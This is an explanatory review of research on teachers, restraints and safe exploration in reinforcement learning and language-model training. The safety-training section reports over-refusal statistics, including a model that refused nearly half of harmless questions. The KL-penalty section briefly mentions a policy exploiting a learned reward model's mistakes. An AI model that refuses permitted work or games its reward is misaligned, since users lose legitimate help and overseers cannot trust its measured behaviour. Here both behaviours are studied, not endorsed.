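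A student can do better by copying a teacher trained for worse conditions than the student will face. Song and colleagues trained teachers with different amounts of motor noise, then trained students to copy them at a noise level of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for a humanoid robot and a small one for a dog-like robot. A teacher trained with noisy motors may learn to act similarly in similar states, so the student loses less when it mistakes one state for another.

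### How often advice can be wrong

Even if a teacher and student see the same things, the teacher may make mistakes. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, varied how often a teacher gave advice and how often the advice was right. Their student moved around a small grid where the goal changed position every ten episodes. Each of five teachers had learned to reach one of the goal's five positions, and the student always consulted the teacher trained for the current position.

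Availability is the probability that the teacher gives advice at a given step. Accuracy is the probability that the advice is the action the teacher considers best; when it isn't, the teacher recommends the action it considers worst. The student must follow any advice it receives. Mesto and Cruz tested both at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, with 50 runs of 1,000 episodes for each combination.

| Teaching | Average reward | Success rate |
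|---|---|---|
| No teacher | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| Availability 0.2, accuracy 0.2 | −14.85 ± 11.23 | 18.1% |
| Availability 0.6, accuracy 0.6 | 0.45 ± 2.31 | 52.3% |
| Availability 1.0, accuracy 1.0 | 9.23 ± 0.43 | 85.0% |

They conclude that students do no better than without a teacher unless availability and accuracy are both at least about 0.6. They tested values in steps of 0.2, so the change could come anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Their boundary also marks an average reward of zero, which is almost 16 points better than having no teacher, so some students below it may still have gained from the advice.

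A rough calculation suggests why the teacher's accuracy matters so much around 0.5. Suppose the teacher advises the student on every move, and recommends either the best action, which takes the student one step towards the goal, or the worst, which takes it one step away. With an accuracy of 0.6, the student gets 0.2 steps closer per move on average and eventually arrives, but with an accuracy of 0.4 it gets 0.2 steps further away.

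The table is weak evidence that very poor teaching does no harm, because the agent without a teacher was already failing in more than 80% of episodes. An agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, and loses 0.1 for each step and 10 for running out of time, so the baseline figures imply that a failed episode scores about −20. Even the worst possible teacher could not lower the average by much more than 4 points, and the results with poor teaching varied by more than twice that.

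The worst teacher in the table also gave little advice. With availability and accuracy both at 0.2, the student was advised to take the worst action in 16% of steps and chose for itself in 80%. An always-available teacher with the same accuracy would have advised the worst action in 80% of steps. Mesto and Cruz's summary of results does not include this much harder test of bad advice.

Two other details make the benefit of good teaching hard to measure. The taught student consulted a teacher chosen to match the current goal, so it received information that the agent without a teacher had to discover. If the best-taught students succeeded in 85% of episodes, they could have averaged at most 8.5 points, so the reported average of 9.23 can't come from the same episodes.

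Some imprecision seemed to help. When Mesto and Cruz gave the teachers a slightly wrong idea of where the goal was, the success rate rose from 66% to 77%. They suggest that the error made the student explore more widely. With larger errors, the success rate fell to 41%.

Wrong advice should do less damage if the student can ignore it. In one of Weihs and colleagues' lava tasks, the teacher acted at random whenever it was within ten steps of the goal. Pure imitation scored 0.02, and reinforcement learning without a teacher scored 0. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored up to 0.74, and ADVISOR scored 0.80. A teacher that was useless near the goal was still much better than none, because the students could learn the last part of the route from reward.

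### The preference for a "conservative" teacher

In a second experiment, Mesto and Cruz let the student choose among five teachers. The goal stayed in one corner of the grid, and each teacher had learned to reach it under a different reward system. The student kept a running total of the reward associated with each teacher and consulted the one with the highest total.

| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Penalty per step |
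|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | 0.1 |
| Low penalty | 10 | 0.01 |
| Balanced | 10 | 0.1 |
| High penalty | 10 | 1.0 |
| Conservative | 5 | 0.05 |

The student consulted the conservative teacher 93.16% of the time and the high-reward teacher 1.49%. Mesto and Cruz interpret this as a preference for safety and consistency over reward. They explain that a student fails often at first, so teachers with small step penalties build up better totals, and the student keeps returning to them.

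The paper's table contradicts this explanation. The low-penalty teacher has a step penalty one fifth as large as the conservative teacher's and a goal reward twice as large. Over 100 unsuccessful steps, the low-penalty teacher would lose 1 point and the conservative teacher would lose 5. On an 18-step route to the goal, the low-penalty teacher would earn about 9.8 points and the conservative teacher about 4.2. If small penalties determined which teacher the student preferred, it should have preferred the low-penalty teacher.

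Something else must therefore have favoured the conservative teacher. The teachers had different starting positions and explored different amounts while learning, and the penalty for running out of time could also differ between them. The selection rule may also have locked in an early lead, because a running total favours a teacher the student has already used many times. For example, a teacher with 100 successes worth 4 points each has a total of 400, while one that earned 10 points on its only trial has a total of 10.

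The conservative teacher was also probably not cautious in any useful sense, because the grid had no hazards and the shortest route to the goal was the best policy under all five reward systems. Fully trained teachers would all have given equally good advice, so any differences must have come from incomplete training.

Mesto and Cruz do not report how well the conservative teacher's students performed, so the experiment can't show whether the preference helped or harmed them. They state that conservative teachers led to faster recovery after the goal moved, in 2–3 episodes instead of 4–5, but their results give these figures for more and less reliable advice in the first experiment, where all the teachers had the same rewards.

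### A student that may depart from its teacher

Nazari, Jahani and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget Your Teacher*, let a student improve on an existing policy but require it to stay within a set distance of that policy. They wanted to make small corrections to established procedures that managers would be reluctant to abandon, such as a maintenance schedule. In their method the designer fixes the permitted distance, whereas the SPACE algorithm of Yang and colleagues adjusts it during training.

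In Nazari and colleagues' main test, the student had to cross a grid, losing 1 point per step and earning 100 at the target. The shortest path was a straight line, but the teacher recommended a zigzag. An agent without a teacher could learn the straight line, so staying close to this teacher could only reduce the reward. As the researchers let the student stray further from the teacher's advice, its reward rose.

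When a student's average distance from the teacher is limited, rejecting confident advice outright uses up much of the allowance. Suppose the teacher gives its preferred action a probability of 98% and the student gives it 1%. By the paper's measure, the distance in that state is roughly 4.5. With an average limit of 0.2, the student can disagree this strongly in only about 4% of states. Students often settled on a policy that was partly random everywhere instead of choosing where to disagree.

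Nazari and colleagues capped the penalty for the largest disagreements between student and teacher, so the student could ignore the teacher completely in some states. With the cap at the 70th or 75th percentile of all disagreements, the student learned to go straight to the target. At the 80th or 85th percentile it made one of the teacher's detours, and at the 95th it made two of them.

Nazari and colleagues also tested a less confident teacher, who recommended the zigzag in some states and random actions in the rest. Students of this teacher earned slightly less on average, and their results varied more. A student that stays close to a teacher who acts at random also acts partly at random. They had to lower the cap much further to reduce this effect, and even at 0.4 the student's policy remained partly random.

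## Do teachers and restraints hold back language models in training?

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its policy gives the probability of each possible next token, and an episode is one complete answer. Developers train such models to reason on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths or coding tasks. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the model writes several answers to the same problem. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The algorithm then calculates

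advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 2 of 8 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

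On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The token's score is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. As in DAgger, the student gets feedback on the situations its own choices lead to. Developers often combine the two methods, with a weight λ on staying close to the teacher.

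### When a useful teacher starts to hold the student back

In *RetireOPD*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The teacher started as a copy of the student but could also read notes on how to do the tasks, and it learned from reward how to use them. The student never saw the notes.

At first the student became more like the teacher, and its success rate rose quickly. Later the two began to diverge, because the reward favoured actions that the teacher was unlikely to choose. The teacher's scores then made those actions less likely even though they succeeded. For a small update, the gain in expected return is roughly proportional to

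|g|² − λ × (g · h)

Here g is the change to the student's parameters that raises return fastest, and h is the change that moves the student away from the teacher fastest. Early in training g · h is negative, so copying the teacher speeds up learning. Once g · h turns positive, the teacher slows learning, and if λ × (g · h) exceeds |g|², the update lowers the return.

RetireOPD checks every five training steps whether the gap between teacher and student has stopped shrinking and whether the student's recent success rate is at least 90% of the teacher's. Once both are true, it withdraws the teacher and the student learns from reward alone. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, then WebShop, for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

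| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (GRPO) | 72.8%, 56.8% | 75.0%, 63.3% | 81.2%, 72.6% |
| Reward only (GiGPO) | 86.7%, 65.0% | 92.2%, 69.5% | 90.8%, 72.8% |
| Teacher only | 71.1%, 69.1% | 74.2%, 66.4% | 86.7%, 78.1% |
| GRPO with a permanent teacher | 87.5%, 69.9% | 82.8%, 74.2% | 92.2%, 81.2% |
| RetireOPD | 89.8%, 75.8% | 93.8%, 77.3% | 95.3%, 84.4% |
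| The teacher itself, with notes | 81.2%, 67.9% | 79.7%, 64.8% | 90.6%, 78.9% |

The student scored up to 11 points lower when the teacher stayed throughout training than when the teacher was withdrawn. But the student with a permanent teacher still did better than GRPO alone in all six comparisons, so keeping this teacher was better than having none. When Yu and colleagues kept the teacher and removed the reward instead, the student's performance fell.

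Withdrawing the teacher at all mattered more than exactly when it was withdrawn. On ALFWorld with the middle-sized model, every withdrawal between steps 50 and 100 led to a success rate of 89.0% to 93.8%, compared with 82.8% with a permanent teacher.

The results also depend on the choice of reward algorithm. GiGPO, which has no teacher, came within 5 points of RetireOPD on ALFWorld and beat the permanent teacher by 9 points at the middle size. On WebShop, RetireOPD led by 8 to 12 points. RetireOPD's teacher also needed its own reward training, which the student's scores do not reflect.

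Students that learned only from a teacher that had not learned the task did much worse than those that learned from reward with no teacher. The 3-billion-parameter student taught only by an untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 38.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 2.3% of WebShop tasks, far below GRPO alone. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model was unreliable even with the notes, succeeding on only 23.4% of ALFWorld tasks. But an untrained teacher could still help a student that also learned from reward. With RetireOPD's method, the 3-billion-parameter student reached 78.1% on ALFWorld with an untrained teacher of its own size and 86.7% with an untrained 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 75.0% for GRPO alone.

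### Why a correct solution may teach the student nothing

A student that never succeeds cannot start learning from reward alone. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *PIVOT* using hard logic puzzles, including the number puzzle Survo, which their student almost never solved.

In an earlier method, POPE, the teacher writes the opening of a solution and the student finishes it. On Survo, the student's later success rate without help was only 0.14%, even when the openings came from solutions verified as correct. POPE rewards the student for finishing but does not train it to write the opening, so the student could not get started by itself. When Yang and colleagues also trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities in the opening, its success rate reached 59.05%.

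Having the teacher score the student's own text has a different weakness. After the student made a mistake, the teacher often gave high probability both to "Wait", which would start a correction, and to words that continued the faulty reasoning. Training therefore pushed the student toward both, without ever showing it a completed correction.

In PIVOT the student writes the first 512 tokens, the teacher continues for up to 4,096 tokens on the puzzles, and the student finishes. The student learns from the final reward and from the teacher's probabilities in the part the teacher wrote. Results on Minesweeper were substantially worse when the teacher wrote the opening too. The teacher therefore seems to help more when it continues the student's own attempt.

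The table compares PIVOT with earlier methods. LUFFY adds a complete teacher solution to each group of answers, and KDRL combines reward with on-policy distillation. AIME is an American mathematics competition. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | Survo | Minesweeper | Hard maths | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.06 | 5.04 | 60.89 | 49.17 |
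| Reward only | 0.05 | 1.94 | 20.70 | 60.62 | 49.74 |
| Copying solutions, then reward | 39.77 | 13.44 | 8.82 | 60.94 | 49.21 |
| LUFFY | 1.30 | 0.81 | 16.66 | 60.68 | 46.93 |
| POPE | 0.03 | 0.00 | 22.09 | 60.00 | 46.61 |
| KDRL | 41.68 | 13.88 | 17.11 | 49.11 | 43.39 |
| PIVOT | 72.90 | 25.44 | 23.05 | 62.24 | 52.08 |

On the puzzles, where reward alone achieved almost nothing, copying solutions and KDRL helped a great deal. On the hard maths problems, which a larger student could sometimes solve, three of the four earlier teaching methods left the student worse off than reward alone. KDRL also left its AIME 2024 score 11.5 points lower than reward alone did. KDRL can therefore help a student that never succeeds on its own but hold back one that already does.

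PIVOT beat training on reward alone on every test in the table. Some of its lead over KDRL may come from withdrawing the teacher rather than from the rest of its design, because PIVOT gradually reduced the weight on the teacher from 0.1 to 0, while KDRL kept it at 0.1 throughout.

### Problems the teacher gets wrong

A teacher that fails a problem may still give useful scores on the student's attempt. Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. They collected the student's answers and the teacher's scores once, then reused them throughout training, so any misleading scores were repeated too.

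One experiment varied how much weight the student gave to scores on problems the teacher had failed. Results are averaged over three sets of competition maths problems.

| Weight on problems the teacher failed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full | 55.0% |
| Zero | 55.5% |
| The same reduced weight for all | 56.4% |
| A separate reduced weight for each answer | 57.1% |

To set the separate weights, Ai and colleagues first trained a copy of the student only on problems the teacher had solved. They then measured whether this training had made each of the student's other answers more or less likely. They gave a weight of 0.35 to answers whose likelihood had risen fairly evenly from start to finish, and 0.15 to the least promising answers.

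Keeping the teacher's failures at a low weight worked better than discarding them, which was only slightly better than trusting them fully. So the problems the teacher failed were still useful for training, but the best and worst options differed by only about 2 points. The comparison has no student trained by reward alone, so it can't show whether having the teacher was better than having none.

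### The penalty for drifting from a starting model

Developers can also restrain a language model by penalising it for moving away from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. This is a form of caution similar to keeping an agent near a baseline policy. The usual objective is

maximise E[reward] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over answers the model writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual reason for the penalty. If the reward comes from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, a policy that only maximises the reward may exploit that model's mistakes.

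The penalty also limits how good the model can become. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the limit for problems where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Rearranged, the result is

best odds of a correct answer = e^(1/β) × reference model's odds

With β = 1, a model that starts with 20% correct answers can reach only about 40%. With β = 0.1, the same model can reach 99.98%, but one that starts with one correct answer in a million can reach only about 2%. Even a perfect learning algorithm could not exceed these limits, so this is an over-tightening loss. It falls mainly on solutions the reference model rarely finds. *SAGE* (2026) and *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argue that penalised models neglect these same solutions.

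At β = 0.001, the limit is nearly 100% unless correct answers are almost impossibly rare. Yet in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a penalty of that size pulled the model back towards its reference in the second stage of training, and its score on AIME 2024 then improved little. This shortfall was probably a learning loss, although the formula gives only a rough guide because algorithms scale reward and penalty differently.

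### What happens without the penalty

Removing the KL penalty can do more damage than keeping it. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that even a very small one (β = 0.0001) prevented the collapse.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in more detail in *ARMOR*. They trained a maths model without a penalty until just before its score on AIME 2024 began to fall, then continued with different values of β. With no penalty the score fell immediately, although the model kept earning more reward on its training problems. Values from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall. A value of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving.

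The penalty failed to prevent the fall partly because it is an average over the answers the model now writes, so it penalizes unfamiliar answers but barely penalizes abandoning good methods the reference model used. The reference in these results was the model's own best version, and performance deteriorated rapidly when the researchers used the original, weaker model instead. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent version of the model, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate training and the updates shrink.

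ARMOR replaces the penalty with examples, adding one correct answer by the reference model to each group so that the model keeps practising methods that work. It also changes the update rule to allow larger steps where the reference model gives an action high probability. Starting from the same best version, it raised the AIME 2024 score from 37.1% to 43.0%, and on a second model from 37.0% to 48.1%, so much of the stagnation under a strong penalty was avoidable.

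A drift penalty can also protect abilities that the current reward does not measure. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* tests this by training models on maths and then on general chat. In the table, the first number in each cell shows how much maths ability the model kept, where 100 means it kept everything and 0 means it lost as much as a model with no penalty. The second number shows how much it improved at chat, where 100 means it improved as much as the model with no penalty.

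| Restraint during chat training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 |
| Usual penalty | 68, 85 | 26, 102 | −340, 78 |
| Penalty averaged over the reference model's answers | 71, 93 | 73, 98 | 45, 102 |
| CoKL | 72, 101 | 75, 101 | 46, 104 |

CoKL, the proposed method, protects only the relative probabilities of correct answers, so the model can still abandon wrong answers and become correct more often. Models trained with CoKL kept about as much maths ability as those trained with the best alternative, and learned chat at least as well as those trained without a penalty. The usual penalty slowed chat learning in two of the three models. Although this penalty is meant to preserve existing abilities, the largest model trained with it did worse at chat and lost over four times as much maths ability as the same model trained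 without a penalty. The cause is unclear.

### What safety training does to reasoning scores

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, often by having it copy examples of refusals. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on s1.1-32B, a model that had already learned to reason. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. One set, called DirectRefusal, had a short fixed thought before each refusal, while the other, from SafeChain, had answers with long reasoning.

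| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model safe but left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered another model's score on graduate-level science questions only from 55.6% to 54.5%, but that model still gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the harmful questions. SafeChain's examples came from a closely related model, so Huang, Hu and colleagues suggested that familiar-looking examples might do less damage.

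*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea by having a smaller model put the safety examples into its own words before training on them. Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

| Safety examples | Reasoning: original, reworded | Safe answers: original, reworded |
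|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5%, 48.7% | 99.5%, 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7%, 44.1% | 98.4%, 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1%, 42.3% | 98.4%, 98.4% |

With R1-ACT, rewording recovered 21 of the 37 lost points without changing the average safety score, so that part of the loss was not necessary for safety. With DirectRefusal, rewording recovered 30 of 39 points, but safety fell by about 3. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as 10 examples were enough to teach the model to refuse, which suggests that much of the usual training adds little safety.

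Other papers also report small losses. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the student generate its own safety examples instead of copying a larger teacher's. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) limits safety training to a small, simple change in the model's parameters, and finds that the model's safety is comparable to that from full training while its reasoning stays close to the original level. In the other direction, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) finds that reward training on checkable tasks can improve reasoning without making a model less safe.

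*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on safety and reasoning together. Whenever the safety update would lower the reasoning reward, the method removes the conflicting part of the update. The average reasoning score changed from 45.9% to 47.4% on the smallest model, from 65.5% to 64.8% on the next and from 73.4% to 73.8% on the third, while all three became much safer. Some individual scores fell, including the middle model's score on one coding test, which dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%. SAVeR² also includes practice on reasoning problems, so a model trained on those problems alone might have improved more.

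### Lost ability, slower learning and extra refusals

A fall in a reasoning score shows that a trained model has become worse at answering, but not that it learns more slowly. To measure learning speed, researchers would have to train copies of a model with and without safety training on the same new task and compare their progress.

A model can also keep its ability but use it less often. Sun and colleagues measured this with harmless questions chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rates below are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

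| Safety training | Harmless questions refused | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1% |

The model trained without harmless examples has the same safety scores as the middle model above, so it appears to be the same model, whose average reasoning score fell by only 0.7 points. It still refused nearly half of these harmless questions. Adding harmless examples to its training more than halved the refusals and lowered safety by about 3 points, so many of the refusals contributed little to safety.

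## Can caution be relaxed as the agent learns?

A restraint that prevents accidents early in training may only hinder learning later, so some methods loosen it over time. SPACE lets the agent move further from a baseline, and RetireOPD withdraws a language model's teacher. Loosening the restraint too early leads to accidents, while loosening it too late wastes experience or keeps the agent from ever learning the best policy.

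### Changing the safeguard as the student improves

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) compares safe training to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Parents start with training wheels, then run behind ready to catch the child, then rely on elbow and knee guards. Each safeguard protects the child, but a child who always used training wheels would never learn to balance.

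Their method, CISR, gives an automatic teacher a set of interventions. Each intervention has trigger states and a rule for where to put the student when it enters one. The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task, only how to carry out the rescue. The student is safe throughout training if

- every unsafe state is also a trigger state, and
- no single action can take the student from outside the trigger states into an unsafe state.

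The trigger states then surround the danger, so the student always triggers a rescue before reaching it. If the danger is a lake on a grid and the student moves one cell at a time, rescuing the student at every cell next to the water is enough.

A student might also come to rely on being rescued, so the teacher limits the average number of rescues per episode. If the limits on rescues and failures during training add up to no more than the real task's limit on failures, any policy that meets the training limits is also safe without the teacher.

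The teacher moves on to the next intervention when the student's average return rises above one threshold and its violation rate falls below another. It finds good thresholds and a good order of interventions by training many students and comparing their final results.

One test used Frozen Lake, a 10×10 grid on which the student slips sideways in 20% of its moves. A soft reset moves the student back one step, while a hard reset sends it back to the start. The success rates are for trained students acting without the teacher.

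| Teaching on Frozen Lake | Success rate | Failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 76.8% | 3,076 |
| Hard reset next to water | 0% | 0 |
| Soft reset next to water | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset up to two cells from water | 82.7% | 0 |
| Earlier curriculum method | 57.4% | 0 |
| CISR | 96.0% | 0 |

The hard reset left students far worse off than having no teacher, because they never explored enough to reach the goal. The soft reset used the same trigger states but left students better off, so what the teacher does after a mistake can matter more than how many states it puts off limits. Changing interventions during training is not enough by itself. The earlier curriculum method, which had to try out the interventions from scratch on every student, also did worse than no teacher.

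CISR's best curriculum began with a soft reset and then switched to a hard one. The soft reset let students find the goal, but it also let them undo mistakes that would end the real task, so their progress levelled off. The hard reset prevented all learning when used from the start, but it helped students who already knew where the goal was because it was closer to the real task.

The second test was Lunar Lander, a continuous-control task in which a spacecraft must land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground it cannot sense. The teacher rescues the craft when it leaves a funnel-shaped region above the pad. The funnel can be narrow or wide.

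| Teaching on Lunar Lander | Success rate | Crash rate after training | Failures in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 88.5% | 7.3% | 1,251 |
| Narrow funnel | 72.7% | 23.4% | 0.9 |
| Wide funnel | 79.2% | 18.7% | 3.5 |
| CISR (narrow, then wide) | 89.2% | 9.5% | 1.7 |

Both fixed interventions prevented nearly all failures in training, but their students later crashed two and a half to three times as often as students who had no teacher. Students in the narrow funnel learned quickly but never saw large parts of the environment. The wide funnel was more realistic but made learning slow. CISR's students succeeded about as often as those without a teacher, so CISR's benefit was safer training.

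Which fixed intervention worked better also depended on the student. Students with a smaller neural network did better with the narrow funnel (81.7%) than with the wide one (72.2%). The curriculum that CISR had found for the larger network still worked for them, with a 92.1% success rate, compared with 94.5% without a teacher.

Finding a curriculum takes a lot of experience. For Lunar Lander, Turchetta and colleagues trained 14 groups of ten students, with 1.5 million steps per student and 210 million in total. If those 140 students failed about as often as students under the fixed interventions, together they had fewer than 500 failures, less than half as many as one student without a teacher. Even the students without a teacher had some restraint, because their algorithm penalised failures.

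### Growing a safe region from a small start

CISR needs someone to supply interventions that are already safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that lets the agent work out what else is safe. SafeOpt chooses among settings, such as patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, and the result of every trial must stay above a safety threshold.

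The agent starts with a few settings that it knows are safe, called the seed set. It also knows a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most the result can change per unit of distance between two settings. It certifies a new setting if, for some setting it has already certified,

lowest plausible result there − L × distance to the new setting ≥ safety threshold

In each round, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain of the certified settings that might be the best or might help certify new ones.

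Suppose a machine has ten settings, the reward must never fall below 2, L is 2 and measurements are exact. The agent knows only that setting 2 is safe.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Setting 2 earns 4, so its neighbours must earn at least 4 − 2 = 2, and the agent can certify settings 1 and 3. Setting 3 earns 5, which certifies setting 4. Setting 4 earns 6, which certifies settings up to two steps away, including 5 and 6. But setting 6 earns only 3, so for all the agent knows, setting 7 could earn 1, and the results from settings 4 and 5 don't rule this out. The search ends, and the agent uses setting 4 from then on, earning 6 per round.

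Settings 7 to 10 are all safe, and setting 10 earns 8. An unrestrained learner could try all ten settings without falling below the threshold, then earn 2 more points per round. In this case the restraint prevents no harm and causes a permanent loss. More trials of settings 1 to 6 would not help, because the agent already knows exactly what they earn.

The agent cannot distinguish this machine from one on which setting 7 is dangerous. Sui and colleagues therefore conclude that no safe algorithm can be sure of finding the best setting overall. They prove that SafeOpt, with high probability, tries only safe settings and gets close to the best one it can reach from the seed set. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) provides the same limited guarantee for other kinds of measurement noise.

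The search also depends on L. With L = 3, the agent can guarantee only 1 point at the settings next to setting 2, which is below the threshold, so it never leaves setting 2 and earns 4 per round. With L = 1, it would certify setting 7 and then find setting 10, but it would also have tried setting 7 if that setting had earned only 1.

Designers rarely know such constants. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) points out that SafeOpt-type algorithms usually depend on a different smoothness bound, which nobody can currently check in practice, and proposes using a Lipschitz bound instead. However, Sui and colleagues warn that overly conservative estimates slow the search considerably. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a study of mobile networks, notes that a poor seed set combined with conservative exploration can keep the search from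 ever leaving its starting region.

### Getting past the gap

A better seed set can solve the problem. If the agent in the example also knew that setting 8 was safe, it could certify settings 7 and 9 and then find setting 10. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) requires a seed set informative enough for the certified region to grow until it includes the best option. For linear constraints, the size of this seed set only has to be proportional to the number of dimensions.

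A robot can sometimes cross the gap between safe regions because it can interrupt a trial. *GoSafe* (2021) lets the robot try a policy that hasn't been certified as safe, and switches to a safe backup policy if the robot gets close to the limit of what the backup can handle. The robot can then discover safe regions that have no certified connection to its starting point.

SafeOpt also uses trials to expand its safe region in every direction, including directions already known to be worse. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes an alternative that expands the region only where the best option might be.

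When actions change the agent's situation, a place can be harmless but impossible to leave, like a crater with steep sides. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) study such environments in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They prove that finding the best exploration policy among all the guaranteed safe ones is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently. Their algorithm searches only some of the safe policies, so it is safe but may miss the best one. It still explored better than classical methods in their experiments, which included a simulated Martian landscape.

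*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines this idea with SafeOpt. The agent visits a new state only if it can certify the state as safe, reach it safely and return safely. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) proves that a region of states certified in a similar way can grow to cover almost everything the agent can safely reach and return from. Its method saves time by sampling only near the edge of the region, where new data can extend it.

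### Exploring with a cautious policy in reserve

A robot controlled by a neural network has far too many possible policies to certify one by one. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a single cautious policy, called the prior policy, which it has learned in a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent explore as long as the prior policy could still finish the episode within the cost limit. Leaving out the discount factor, the agent may take its own action if

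cost so far + pessimistic estimate of future cost < cost limit

The estimate assumes the prior policy takes over after the proposed action, and it adds a penalty wherever the agent's model of the environment is uncertain. If the action fails the test, the prior policy acts instead.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a car has already incurred a cost of 10. The model predicts that cutting a corner will add 9, and SOOPER adds a penalty of 8 for uncertainty. The total of 27 exceeds the limit, so the prior policy drives. Later, more data reduce the penalty to 3 and the total to 22, so the car may cut the corner. SOOPER thus relaxes its caution in the situations the agent has learned about.

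Between episodes, the agent practises in its own model. A practice run ends whenever the test would fail, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid needing the prior policy when it can do better itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, which helps it collect the data that will loosen the restraint.

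In tests on two tasks, the agent used the prior policy less and less as training went on. When Wendl and colleagues trained the agent without early termination, it kept incurring high costs and did not reach the best safe performance.

They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and that the regret over N episodes is at most of the order of

Γ^(7/2) × √N

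Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment and grows as the agent collects data. Ignoring logarithms, this bound guarantees that average regret per episode shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. The result therefore suits environments that behave fairly smoothly and predictably.

The proof assumes Gaussian random disturbances, known bounds on how sharply the environment can change, and a best safe policy whose cost is strictly below the allowed limit. The most demanding assumption is that, from every state, the prior policy incurs no more cost than the best safe policy. A prior policy that drives safely on ordinary roads could fail this condition if it can't recover from a skid that only an exploring agent would get into.

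Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the environment differed from the one the prior policy had trained in. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit on all five and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. On a navigation task where the prior policy came from recorded data, SOOPER also earned more than CRPO and a primal-dual method, which do not guarantee safety during learning. Greater caution did not reduce the reward on that task. On a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and stayed within the limit.

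SOOPER reached the best performance starting from each of three prior policies with different levels of caution, so a more cautious prior policy did not limit how well the agent eventually performed. However, with greater pessimism during learning, the agent complied with the limit more consistently but earned less reward than with low pessimism.

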